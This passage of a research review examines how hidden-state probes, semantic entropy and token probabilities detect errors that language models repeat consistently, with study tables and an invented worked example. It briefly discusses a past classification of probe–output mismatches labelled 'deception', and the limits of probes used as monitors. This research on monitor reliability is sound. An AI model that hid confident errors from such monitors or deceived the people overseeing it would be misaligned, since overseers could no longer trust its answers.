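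The researcher must also choose a layer and a token position. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt precedes the answer, so a probe there can only estimate whether the model will get the question right. The hidden state at the end of the answer also reflects the particular answer given, so it is better suited to comparison with that answer's consistency score. Kossen and colleagues got good results from middle and late layers. For full-sentence answers, the best layers were more often in the middle, perhaps because the last layers mostly serve to predict the next word. Trying every layer and reporting the best result on the test data would overstate the probe's accuracy. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, avoided this by choosing in advance the layer 70% of the way through the model.

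The prompt also affects how well probes work. When Srey and colleagues asked for one sentence of reasoning before each multiple-choice answer, the models were no less accurate, but the probes became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Longer reasoning reversed part of this decline. Srey and colleagues recommend asking for direct answers by default, although reasoning improved both the answers and the probes in some cases on competition maths.

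Fitting the probe is ordinary logistic regression. Each number in the hidden state $h$ is first put on a common scale by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. With the rescaled state written as $\tilde h$, the probe computes

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \tilde h + b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the average of $-\ln p$ over the right answers and $-\ln(1-p)$ over the wrong ones, where $p$ is the probe's output. An output of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.92 if the answer is right and 0.51 if it is wrong. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so the probe has far more weights than a few hundred training answers can determine. It could separate those answers perfectly even if the labels were random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and judge the probe only on answers left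 out of training.

A probe's raw output is not a trustworthy probability, so an output of 0.4 does not reliably mean a 40% chance that the answer is right. The probes that Srey and colleagues trained on the last token's hidden state averaged an AUROC of 0.82 on new questions from the same datasets, but their probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. Some of that gap is noise, since each test set had only about 200 answers. A researcher can correct the rest by setting aside a third group of labelled answers and using it to fit a simple adjustment to the scores, such as a single temperature.

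The last step is to test the finished probe on a different dataset. This is the most important result if the probe will be used as a monitor, because users will rarely ask the questions in the training set.

### How the training target fixes the meaning

The same formula can predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Kossen and colleagues trained semantic entropy probes this way, without labeling answers as right or wrong. For each question, they saved a hidden state from the greedy answer, drew ten samples at temperature 1, and computed the semantic entropy of the samples. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that made entropy within each group as uniform as possible, then fitted logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs only a single hidden state instead of ten samples.

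The probe predicted disagreement well, with an AUROC for high entropy between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. The AUROC was only slightly lower when the prediction was made before the model began to answer. To check that the probes were not relying on a coincidence, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although its training data had included no such passages. The results on biomedical questions were less convincing. Even early layers scored very high on them, probably because many were yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for different answers.

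A semantic entropy probe therefore estimates consistency with little compute, but it is a poor independent check on consistency. Suppose the probe predicts high entropy for the time-zone question, but all fifteen sampled answers are Russia. The prediction was most likely wrong. The probe may instead have detected variation that the samples missed by chance, which would be useful to know, but drawing more samples would test this directly. During training, an answer that the model repeats gets the low-entropy label whether it is right or wrong, so the probe doesn't learn to flag errors that the model repeats consistently.

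A correctness probe can flag a wrong answer that the model repeats, because the probe's labels come from outside the model. Those labels also limit what its score means. A calibrated score of 0.4 shows that errors are predictable from the hidden state, which is useful to a monitor whatever the reason. It does not show that the model represents any doubt about Russia, or that such doubt would affect what the model does. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe may have learned to recognise a subject in which the model does badly. In the time-zone example, the probe could give 40% because the model often fails geography questions about which country has the most of something, even if nothing in the hidden state relates to Russia in particular.

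### Ruling out simpler explanations

A control task can test for this kind of shortcut. Researchers keep the hidden states and the type of classifier but replace the correctness labels with arbitrary ones, for example by tossing a coin once for each subject area. If a probe trained on the arbitrary labels predicts them for unseen questions about as well as the original probe predicts correctness, the original probe's success may show only that hidden states encode the subject and that the classifier can memorise a label for each one.

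Li and colleagues measured how much hidden states add to information available from outside the model. Their baseline combined the question, the text of the answer, its length and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement between samples. Adding a hidden-state probe changed AUROC by different amounts on two cybersecurity tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B had to recall the code for a described weakness or attack technique, the gain was 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, it was 0.039 once the baseline included the model's full response. The recall task left little room for improvement because it counted a response as wrong if the code did not exist, and for the other model in the study, the code alone predicted this with an AUROC of 0.98. The multiple-choice gain was small, but its confidence interval of 0.026 to 0.052 excluded zero.

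Other comparisons are less favourable to probes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a hidden-state probe with features of the prompt, including how obscure the question is. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the prompt features across all questions, but 2.5 points less accurately among the obscure ones. The paper argues that this is to be expected, because hidden states must encode whether the model will refuse a question, but need not encode whether its answer is correct, which depends on the world. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found that plain token probabilities beat probes in the five largest of seven models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for token probabilities and 0.671 for probes. For Pythia-6.9B, the results table gives 0.761 and 0.660, a gap of 0.101,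 although the abstract gives the gap as 0.157.

Srey and colleagues also passed finished claims through a second model and applied probes to that model's internal activity. These probes often predicted errors about as well as probes on the original model, and sometimes better. Because the second model had not produced the claims, its activity cannot contain the original model's uncertainty. A probe that predicts errors may therefore reveal little about the model that wrote the answer.

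The hidden states could still encode uncertainty despite these results. If that uncertainty also affects the model's wording and token probabilities, a baseline built from the output already includes most of it. The gains are also averages over all answers, but to detect repeated errors, we need to know how much the probe adds when the samples agree.

### Which probes transfer

Testing probes on new data is another way to check the stronger reading, that they detect a general signal of doubt. A probe that has only learned which subjects a model is bad at should fail when the subjects change. Srey and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3-8B on one dataset and tested them on others, some with the same type of task, such as a second set of short-answer questions, and some with a different type, such as multiple choice.

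| What the probe reads | AUROC, same type of task | AUROC, different type |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Share of attention on the prompt | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Variation between layers, with token entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Average probability of the top token | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The probe in the third row uses how much of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, goes to the prompt rather than to the answer so far. It transferred best within a type of task, but was close to guessing on other types. The probe in the fourth row uses only three numbers: the average token entropy and two measures of how much the hidden state's direction and spread change from layer to layer. It performed worse than the third-row probe within a type of task, but its performance barely dropped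 on other types.

That makes compressed measures attractive for a monitor that will face unfamiliar questions, with some reservations. When Srey and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 3 12B, compressed measures again held up better than raw hidden states, but the ranking of individual measures changed substantially. Probes trained on a single number were also unstable, because such a probe mainly learns whether a high value goes with right or wrong answers, and that relationship sometimes reversed between datasets.

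Longer texts were harder still. Srey and colleagues split biographies written by Qwen3-8B into single claims and trained a hidden-state probe on 256 of them. The probe scored 0.78 on other claims from the same set but averaged 0.62 on eight other sets, on subjects such as artworks, cities and films. Token entropy, which needs no training, averaged 0.68 on those eight.

In tests by Kossen and colleagues, semantic entropy probes predicted errors about as well as correctness probes on familiar datasets and better on datasets left out of training, where their AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on outside facts. This advantage is of limited use for repeated answers because semantic entropy probes predict how much the samples will vary.

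Researchers disagree about whether a probe should be more complex than logistic regression. Srey and colleagues found that small neural networks helped with weak inputs but generally transferred worse. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared logistic regression with twelve more elaborate designs, and none of them clearly beat it. Almost all the signal lay along one direction in the hidden states, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that non-linear probes trained only on trivia did best in five of six tests on other datasets. Lee and colleagues limit their claim to a controlled design with paired examples, so their result is weak evidence about transfer. The other two studies conflict more directly, but they used different models, datasets and training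 methods, and neither result is strong enough to justify choosing a probe without testing both kinds on the intended questions.

### Training on artificially induced uncertainty

A correctness probe needs wrong answers to learn from, but strong models get most of the available questions right. A probe trained on easy questions therefore has few errors to learn from and gives high scores to everything. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to solve this by damaging a copy of the model. One version used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model's attention layers, and the other used unlearning, which ran training in reverse on science questions to make the copy worse at them. They trained a probe on the damaged copy's hidden states with 1,000 easy questions, then applied it to the original model, whose answers were unchanged,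 on hard ones.

The main measure of success was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. There were twelve comparisons, covering three models, two hard test sets, and probes placed before or after the answer. Dropout improved the score in eleven comparisons and unlearning in ten. For Llama 3.1 8B on graduate-level science questions, dropout cut the score from 0.494 to 0.227 with the probe placed after the answer.

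Most of the improvement came from calibration. In that Llama example, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 55 to 18 percentage points, but AUROC also fell, from 0.685 to 0.624. Dropout lowered AUROC in six of the twelve comparisons. A simple explanation is that a probe trained on a model that often fails gives lower scores in general, and lower scores are closer to the truth on hard questions even if the probe is no better at picking out the errors. Llama was right on only 24.7% of those science questions, so a predictor that output 0.247 every time would have a Brier score of 0.186, better than the probe's. The dropout probe beats a constant set to the model's accuracy in only two of the twelve comparisons. The constant has an unfair advantage, because nobody knows a model's accuracy on new questions beforehand, but the comparison shows how little the improved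 scores distinguish one answer from another.

Hager and colleagues offer evidence that the type of damage matters. Damaging later layers worked less well, and training on ambiguous or unanswerable questions did not help. These results suggest that the induced uncertainty is somewhat similar to real uncertainty. On easy questions, dropout worsened the Brier score in five of six comparisons, while unlearning usually matched or improved it.

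This kind of training can greatly change how many answers a monitor with a fixed threshold counts as internally uncertain. If a probe's scores fall from around 0.9 to around 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 will flag many more repeated answers, even if the ranking of the answers stays the same.

### Changing the state to see what the model does

If a model uses a state, changing that state should change its behaviour. Roy and colleagues found the direction in hidden-state space that separated right answers from wrong ones, and added multiples of it to the hidden state just before the model answered. They tried six strengths on each of seven models, and no wrong answer became right. They suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that a push at a single layer and position may be too crude. Another problem is that doubting a wrong answer does not supply the right one. Someone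 made to doubt that Russia has the most time zones does not learn from this that the answer is France. A test of whether the direction represents doubt should therefore look for hesitation rather than corrected answers.

Kumaran and colleagues measured hesitation in Gemma 3 27B by giving it four-option questions with a fifth option to decline to answer. From the questions it answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which it barely did. They used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a direction for confidence, which they then added to or subtracted from the model's hidden states on 500 new questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of these under the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence.

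This is good evidence that a state related to confidence affects what the model does, but weaker evidence about correctness probes. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so the direction probably includes some inclination to decline. They also derived it from the model's output probabilities rather than from whether its answers were correct, so a correctness probe may measure something different. Their results also suggest that token probabilities do not capture all of a model's confidence. In all four models they analysed, confidence stated in words helped predict when the model would decline, even after they accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at predicting which answers were right.

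Braun and colleagues also changed behaviour without correctness labels, using directions built from words that express doubt and certainty. Pushing hidden states towards doubt made models hesitate even on simple questions. But a direction built from words of doubt probably makes those words more likely, so hesitant text alone does not show that the model has become less sure of its answer. A more direct test would push hidden states along a correctness probe's weights and count how often the model declines to answer. If it declined more often as the probe's score fell, this would be evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

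## Counting how often the measures disagree

A researcher who has a consistency score and an internal measure for the same answers can use a simple table to count how often the two disagree. The table sorts answers by whether the model repeats them, whether the internal measure indicates that the model is unsure of them, and whether they are right. Most studies report only one or two of the table's numbers and divide by different totals, which is partly why published rates of repeated errors range from about 5% to 48%.

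### Building the table

The researcher needs questions with known answers. The model answers each question by greedy decoding. The researcher marks that answer right or wrong, records its probe score or probability, and counts how many randomly sampled answers have the same meaning. The mark, the internal measure and the count must all refer to the same answer, because a low probe score for the answer "France" is no evidence that the model doubts the answer "Russia".

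The threshold for doubt has to be set on separate questions from those counted in the table. Otherwise the researcher could choose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones on those questions, and the result would look better than it would on new ones. A trained probe therefore requires three sets of questions, one to train it, one to set the threshold, and one to fill in the table.

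In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gives the same answer in every sample for 700 of them. Of those 700 answers, 70 are wrong. A probe with a threshold set beforehand flags 42 of the 70 wrong answers and 50 of the 630 right ones as uncertain.

| Repeated answers | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe doubts the answer | 42 | 50 | 92 |
| Probe does not doubt it | 28 | 580 | 608 |
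| Total | 70 | 630 | 700 |

The probe flags 92 of the 700 repeated answers (13%) as uncertain, including 60% of the wrong ones. Of the flagged answers, 46% are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest, so a flagged answer is about ten times as likely to be wrong. Still, slightly more than half of the flagged answers are correct.

Every reported rate has to name its denominator, because the same 42 answers are 4.2% of all the questions, 6% of the repeated answers, 46% of the doubted repeated answers and 60% of the repeated errors. If 130 of the 300 answers that varied are also wrong, the 42 are 21% of all the model's errors. Writing that the probe "catches 60% of errors" instead of "60% of repeated errors" would then nearly triple its apparent success.

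Some of these rates also depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose only 14 of the 700 repeated answers were wrong, and the probe still flagged 60% of the wrong ones and 8% of the right ones as doubtful. It would flag about 8 wrong answers and 54 right ones, so only 13% of the flagged answers would be wrong instead of 46%. The probe would be no worse, but a person checking the flagged answers would find far fewer errors.

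Small counts also make the rate imprecise. With 70 repeated errors, the 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 71%. If the probe doubted 6 of 10, the interval would run from 31% to 83%. A strong model makes few errors on an ordinary test, so measuring its rate precisely takes many questions or very hard ones.

### Disagreement that comes from the thresholds

Two measures can disagree on most questions simply because one has a much stricter threshold. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of judging whether a model knows the answer to a question. They used 1,000 questions to set thresholds and train classifiers, then tested the methods on another 1,000. On exam questions from many academic subjects, token probability and a classifier trained on hidden states agreed on 40% of questions for Mistral-7B, 78% for Llama 3.1 8B and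 86% for Llama 3.1 70B. On questions about everyday situations, some pairs of methods agreed only 7% of the time for Mistral-7B.

Two unrelated methods that each rejected half the questions would agree on half of them by chance. Agreement of 7% is far below that, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the low agreement to very different rejection rates. A method that accepts nearly everything will hardly ever agree with one that rejects nearly everything, however informative each is. High agreement is also hard to interpret. Two unrelated methods that each accept 93% of questions would agree on 87% of them, so the 86% for the largest Llama model may only mean that both methods rarely rejected a question. A study that reports an agreement rate should also report each method's rejection rate.

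The standard procedure for choosing a threshold can fail by producing extreme values. Some were as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01, which made a method reject or accept almost every question. Zhao and colleagues replaced these values with 0.5. Much of the apparent instability in confidence stated in words had come from the threshold, since this change raised the overlap between decisions before and after shuffling the answer options from 0.05 to 0.48, where 1 means identical decisions.

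A method can doubt the same number of answers under two prompts but doubt different answers. When Mistral-7B judged its own answers, its score for finding knowledge gaps stayed at 0.50 after small changes to the prompt, but shuffling the options reduced the overlap between its original and new decisions to 0.46.

Repeating an experiment does not correct a badly placed threshold. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found 90 disagreements in one direction and 9 in the other, then 86 and 9 in a second run with the same threshold. The paper predicted that features of the questions would determine the type of disagreement, but no feature had a significant effect within any single experimental condition.

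### The first comparison of outputs and probes

Researchers disagreed about what such conflicts mean before they had good counts of them. Some had found that probes on hidden states were slightly more accurate than a model's own answers, and compared the difference to deception. Liu and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They trained linear probes on the final layer and compared each probe's probability for an answer with the model's own output probability. The three datasets contained yes-or-no questions, two-option science questions, and true-or-false claims.

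They sorted the mismatches into three classes. In "confabulation", the output is wrong with high confidence and the probe has low confidence. In "heterogeneity", the output and the probe are each more accurate on different groups of questions. In "deception", which they put in quotation marks, the output is wrong with high confidence and the probe is right with high confidence. They took that label from earlier papers and explicitly did not claim that the models intended anything.

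In most mismatches, at least one of the two, the probe or the model's output, was uncertain, but confident contradictions were common on the set of true or false claims. The models' outputs on that set were right only 51.1% and 50.4% of the time, close to guessing, while the probes reached 63.5% and 71.0%. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format for each experiment and thought a better one probably existed, especially for this dataset. If a prompt makes a model assign high probability to "true" for almost every claim, a reasonable probe will often contradict it, even without any deception.

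On the other two datasets, the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, so a disagreement between them did not show which to trust. A weighted average of the two was sometimes more accurate than either. For GPT-J on the science questions, the average was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the output and 88.6% for the probe, so each evidently contained some information that the other lacked.

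"Confabulation" is the closest of these classes to a repeated error with low probe confidence, but they differ. Liu and colleagues measured output probability and did not draw repeated samples, and even a highly probable answer may vary across samples. The class also contains only wrong answers, so in the invented table it would cover the 42 errors with low probe confidence but not the 50 right answers with low probe confidence, and a monitor has to handle both.

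### Confident errors about things the model knows

Later work on newer models mostly counted errors that the model was certain of. To exclude errors that came from missing or false knowledge, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, kept only questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy run and five random samples. They then put each question after a short preamble. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains spelling mistakes, a weak student tries to pass a test. If the model now gave a wrong answer, they counted it as an error despite knowledge.

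They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers counted as certain plus the number of right answers counted as uncertain. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers, for example, a threshold that counts 20 wrong answers as certain and 25 right answers as uncertain misclassifies 45. They used equal numbers of wrong and right answers because errors are rare in the natural mix, and a threshold fitted to that mix would mainly reduce the number of right answers counted as uncertain. It would be lower, so more errors would count as certain.

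Even with the stricter threshold, 10% to 40% of these errors counted as certain. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, raised the certainty of errors. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the original Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version, so a fixed cutoff would have given very different counts for the two.

The certain errors overlapped across the two preambles more than chance would explain. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of cases that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For Mistral on trivia, with certainty measured by probability, the similarity was 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors.

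In *HACK*, the follow-up, Simhi and colleagues used more natural prompts, including plain requests for accurate answers, and got the range of 9% to 43%. These are again percentages of the errors made despite knowledge, which are a small part of all answers. Mistral consistently knew the answer to 31% of questions drawn from real web searches. Under the natural prompts, it got about 9% of those wrong, and the probability measure put about 40% of these errors above the threshold. Multiplying the three figures shows that errors above the threshold are a much smaller share of all the questions, about 1.1%. This is approximate because the figures come from slightly different sets of prompts.

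The method assumes that the model knew the right answer. To test this, Simhi and colleagues took the average difference between internal activations for right and wrong answers and added it at 48 units of the model's attention mechanism. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors despite knowledge, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions that the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although most of the errors despite knowledge remained. The intervention does not test whether the certainty measures are valid.

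The rates of 9% to 43% in these studies do not estimate how often an internal measure flags repeated errors as uncertain. An error that is certain by token probability has not been flagged by that measure, so it belongs with the 28 unflagged errors in the invented table, not the 42 flagged ones. An error with low semantic entropy is consistent across samples, but may or may not be internally uncertain.

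The published rates set limits on that number. If a share $r$ of errors is consistent and a share $d$ is internally uncertain, the share that is both must lie between $\max(0,\ r+d-1)$ and the smaller of $r$ and $d$. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on the web-search questions, 31.2% of the errors were certain by semantic entropy and 71.3% were uncertain by first-token probability, so between 2.5% and 31.2% were consistent but internally uncertain. This range is too wide to be of much use, and the entropy threshold may also count some answers that vary a little as consistent. Anyone with the original data could compute an exact count.

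*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines the same overlap, but starts with errors to which instruction-tuned models gave a high probability. Over 68% of these errors persisted across ten new samples, and the answer changed in up to a third.

### Whether different scores doubt the same answers

A researcher can compare two scores without setting a threshold by checking whether the same answers rank as most uncertain under both. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions, using semantic entropy, P(True) and a graph-based score. The graph-based score links the sampled answers in a network by similarity and estimates how many separate meanings they contain. They compared the most uncertain 10%, 20% and 30% of questions under each score. The last row below shows the overlap expected by chance between two unrelated scores.

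| Jaccard similarity | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Semantic entropy and graph score | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Graph score and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two unrelated scores | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

With 1,000 questions, a similarity of 0.080 would mean that the two lists of 100 shared only about 15 questions, when chance alone would give 10. Semantic entropy and P(True) thus gave nearly unrelated rankings of the most uncertain questions. The graph score uses sampled answers, as semantic entropy does, but it overlapped more with P(True) than with semantic entropy, so the difference between sampling and internal measures cannot fully explain the low overlap. Ties may be part of the reason. Semantic entropy based on a handful of samples can take only a few values, so many questions may share the highest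 score, and which of them enter the top tenth is then arbitrary.

The comparison provides little direct evidence about repeated answers, because an answer that never varies has the lowest possible semantic entropy and would not appear among the most uncertain tenth. The table shows that the scores rank questions very differently, so conflicts are likely, but it does not show how often P(True) is low for an answer the model always repeats.

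Chen and colleagues use these results to argue that most uncertainty scores only cluster a model's outputs. The argument is strong for semantic entropy but weaker for P(True), which doesn't group answers. They argue that P(True) tests whether an answer falls in a region of the model's hidden-state space associated with high confidence, and they show a plot in which answers with high and low P(True) occupy separate areas. But the model computes P(True) from those same hidden states, so some separation is to be expected. The plot also doesn't show whether answers in the confident region are more often right. Checking that requires answers marked right or wrong, and in the test by Matta and colleagues described earlier, P(True) did only somewhat better than chance.

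They exempt token entropy, groups of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on answers marked right or wrong. The last exemption matters when choosing an internal measure, because a correctness probe can learn to flag repeated errors from outside labels, which P(True) usually lacks. The probe and P(True) could therefore give quite different counts for the same repeated answers without either count being wrong.

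### How many repeated errors newer models make

Studies of newer models mostly count repeated errors without any internal measure, probably because the providers of closed models don't release hidden states. Their results show how many repeated errors researchers would have to check for internal uncertainty.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) measures how consistently models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer versions of a question that should all have the same answer. Of its 23,170 observations, 5.24% were both highly consistent and wrong. In 77.7% of those cases, or about 4% of all observations, the model gave the identical wrong answer to all three versions. Some of these answers would probably change under a fourth or fifth wording.

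The figure is much higher on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. In a smaller test with ten samples on each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers.

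Some of this agreement may have come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 56% of them. A model that always picks option C looks consistent when the order is fixed, even if it has no stable answer to the question. Ding also notes that a minority of the questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make a model that consistently gives the correct answer look consistently wrong.

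Ding compared agreement with P(True), an internal measure, but only on 50 of these questions and with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.19 for P(True), with wide and overlapping confidence intervals. These correlations cannot show how many of the repeated answers had a low P(True).

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* compares consistency with correctness for agents, which carry out a task in several steps. Four models with search tools each attempted 200 questions ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistent and right on 67.5% of the questions and consistent and wrong on 10%. GPT-5 was consistent and right on 61.5% and consistent and wrong on 9%. Both models were therefore wrong on about 13% of the questions they answered consistently, far below the 85% that automatic scoring gave for hard tasks.

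The paper's definition of a hard task explains much of the contrast. It counts a task as hard if these same four models averaged below 40% accuracy on it, so most attempts in that group had to be wrong, whether or not the models were consistent. Under a more lenient scoring rule, which accepted answers such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", consistent behaviour was associated with higher accuracy even on the hard tasks, by 9 to 16 percentage points. The paper also measures consistency by the sequence of actions, so two runs can count as different even if they end in the same answer.

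The study still suggests that consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors in models that behave more consistently. The share was 61% for Claude but only 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. This fits with Tan and colleagues' finding that the share of repeated errors rises in larger models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) adds that reasoning before answering makes errors more consistent. If so, counts from models that answer directly may underestimate consistent errors in current reasoning models.

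### The closest published result to a full table

No published study seems to report the full table, with an internal threshold fixed in advance, for a model released in 2026. The closest study, *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), covers three older models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. It uses about 6,100 questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. To answer one, a model has to find the right figures in a long text and use them to calculate, for example, a ratio or a percentage change.

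Each model reasoned in writing and gave one greedy answer, which a program checked against the known result. Wang then drew eight random samples at temperature 0.7 and counted the answer as repeated if all eight matched it. Answers matched if they were within 2% of each other, ignoring differences of scale, so 0.12 and 12 counted as the same number. To save computing time, Wang drew these samples for every wrong answer but only 1,500 of the right ones for each model, and gave the right ones more weight to compensate.

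| Share of all answers | Repeated, right | Repeated, wrong | Varied, right | Varied, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% |

Of the repeated answers, 23% were wrong for Qwen, 20% for Gemma and 15% for Llama. Repeated errors made up 62% of Qwen's errors, 44% of Gemma's and 13% of Llama's. Llama was the least accurate model, but it made the fewest repeated errors because its answers varied so often. A monitor that treats repeated answers as reliable would therefore miss most of Qwen's errors and catch most of Llama's.

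These counts are less exact than they look, for two reasons. When all eight samples match, the 95% lower bound on the answer's probability at the sampling settings is only about 0.69, so some of the repeated answers would have varied with more samples. Wang also estimates that 4% to 6% of the marks are wrong. These marking errors matter most where the model makes few real errors, because a few right answers marked wrong can then make up much of the "repeated and wrong" group.

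Wang then scored the same answers with a correctness probe, which was tested on questions about documents not used in its training. For Qwen, the study reports the results of reviewing the repeated answers with the lowest probe scores. The error rate among the remaining answers can be calculated from the other figures.

| Share of repeated answers flagged | Wrong among the flagged | Wrong among the rest | Share of repeated errors flagged |
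|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 45% | 13% | 60% |

The second row resembles the invented example, in which the probe also flagged 60% of the repeated errors and 46% of the flagged answers were wrong. But Wang's probe flagged 30% of the repeated answers, compared with 13% in the example, and 13% of the answers it didn't flag were wrong, compared with 5%. Qwen made many more repeated errors than the invented model, so the probe could flag many more right answers and still have a similar share of errors among its flags.

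Neither row shows how often the probe disagrees with repetition, because Wang chose the 5% and the 30% to represent how much work a reviewer could do. Counting disagreements with a threshold of 0.5 would be misleading, because Wang trained the probe with equal total weight on right and wrong answers, although Qwen was right about 70% of the time. If the probe is otherwise accurate, an answer that scores 0.5 has about the average chance of being right, which is 70% rather than 50%. A meaningful threshold would first require adjusting the scores to the actual proportions of right and wrong answers.

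For newer models, the published figures give only an upper limit on the missing cell, which holds repeated errors that an internal measure flags as uncertain. The cell cannot exceed the total share of repeated errors, which is 5.24% of the observations in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, about 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tasks in the agent study, and about 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers in Ding's small test. Each study uses its own definition of consistency. The lower limit is zero in every case. If a probe flagged 60% of the repeated errors, as Wang's did at the larger review budget, the shares would be about 3%, 6% and 19%, but it is unknown whether a probe would do that well on these models.

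## Testing whether internal measures catch repeated errors

An internal measure can catch repeated errors only if it scores them differently from right answers. Ordinary tests don't show whether it does, because they mix repeated errors with errors that vary between samples, and a measure can do well on average by detecting only the varying ones. A more useful test excludes the varying errors and checks how well the measure separates repeated errors from right answers.

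### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, on trivia and science questions. They counted self-consistent errors as defined earlier, drawing fifteen samples per question at temperature 0.5 and treating two answers as the same in meaning if each entailed the other. The number of these errors fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten, so a few more samples would probably have changed little at that temperature. Llama 3.1 70B marked the answers against reference answers, and human checkers disagreed with 1 mark in 300.

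They counted errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These are the trivia results:

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
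| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

On trivia questions, the number of repeated errors rose sharply with size among the small models and then levelled off or fell, although Tan and colleagues describe it as stable or slightly rising with size. Between Llama's 8B and 70B models, repeated errors fell by 21%, while other errors fell by 54%. Resampling may therefore miss a larger share of a larger model's errors, even if that model makes fewer repeated errors in total.

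### How much each measure loses

For four models, Tan and colleagues built two sets of answers from each dataset. In one set, every wrong answer was a self-consistent error, and in the other, every wrong answer varied across samples. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so that a probe wouldn't do worse on repeated errors just because it had fewer to learn from. The ranges below cover the four models and both datasets.

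| Measure | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Correctness probe, tested on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Correctness probe, tested on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

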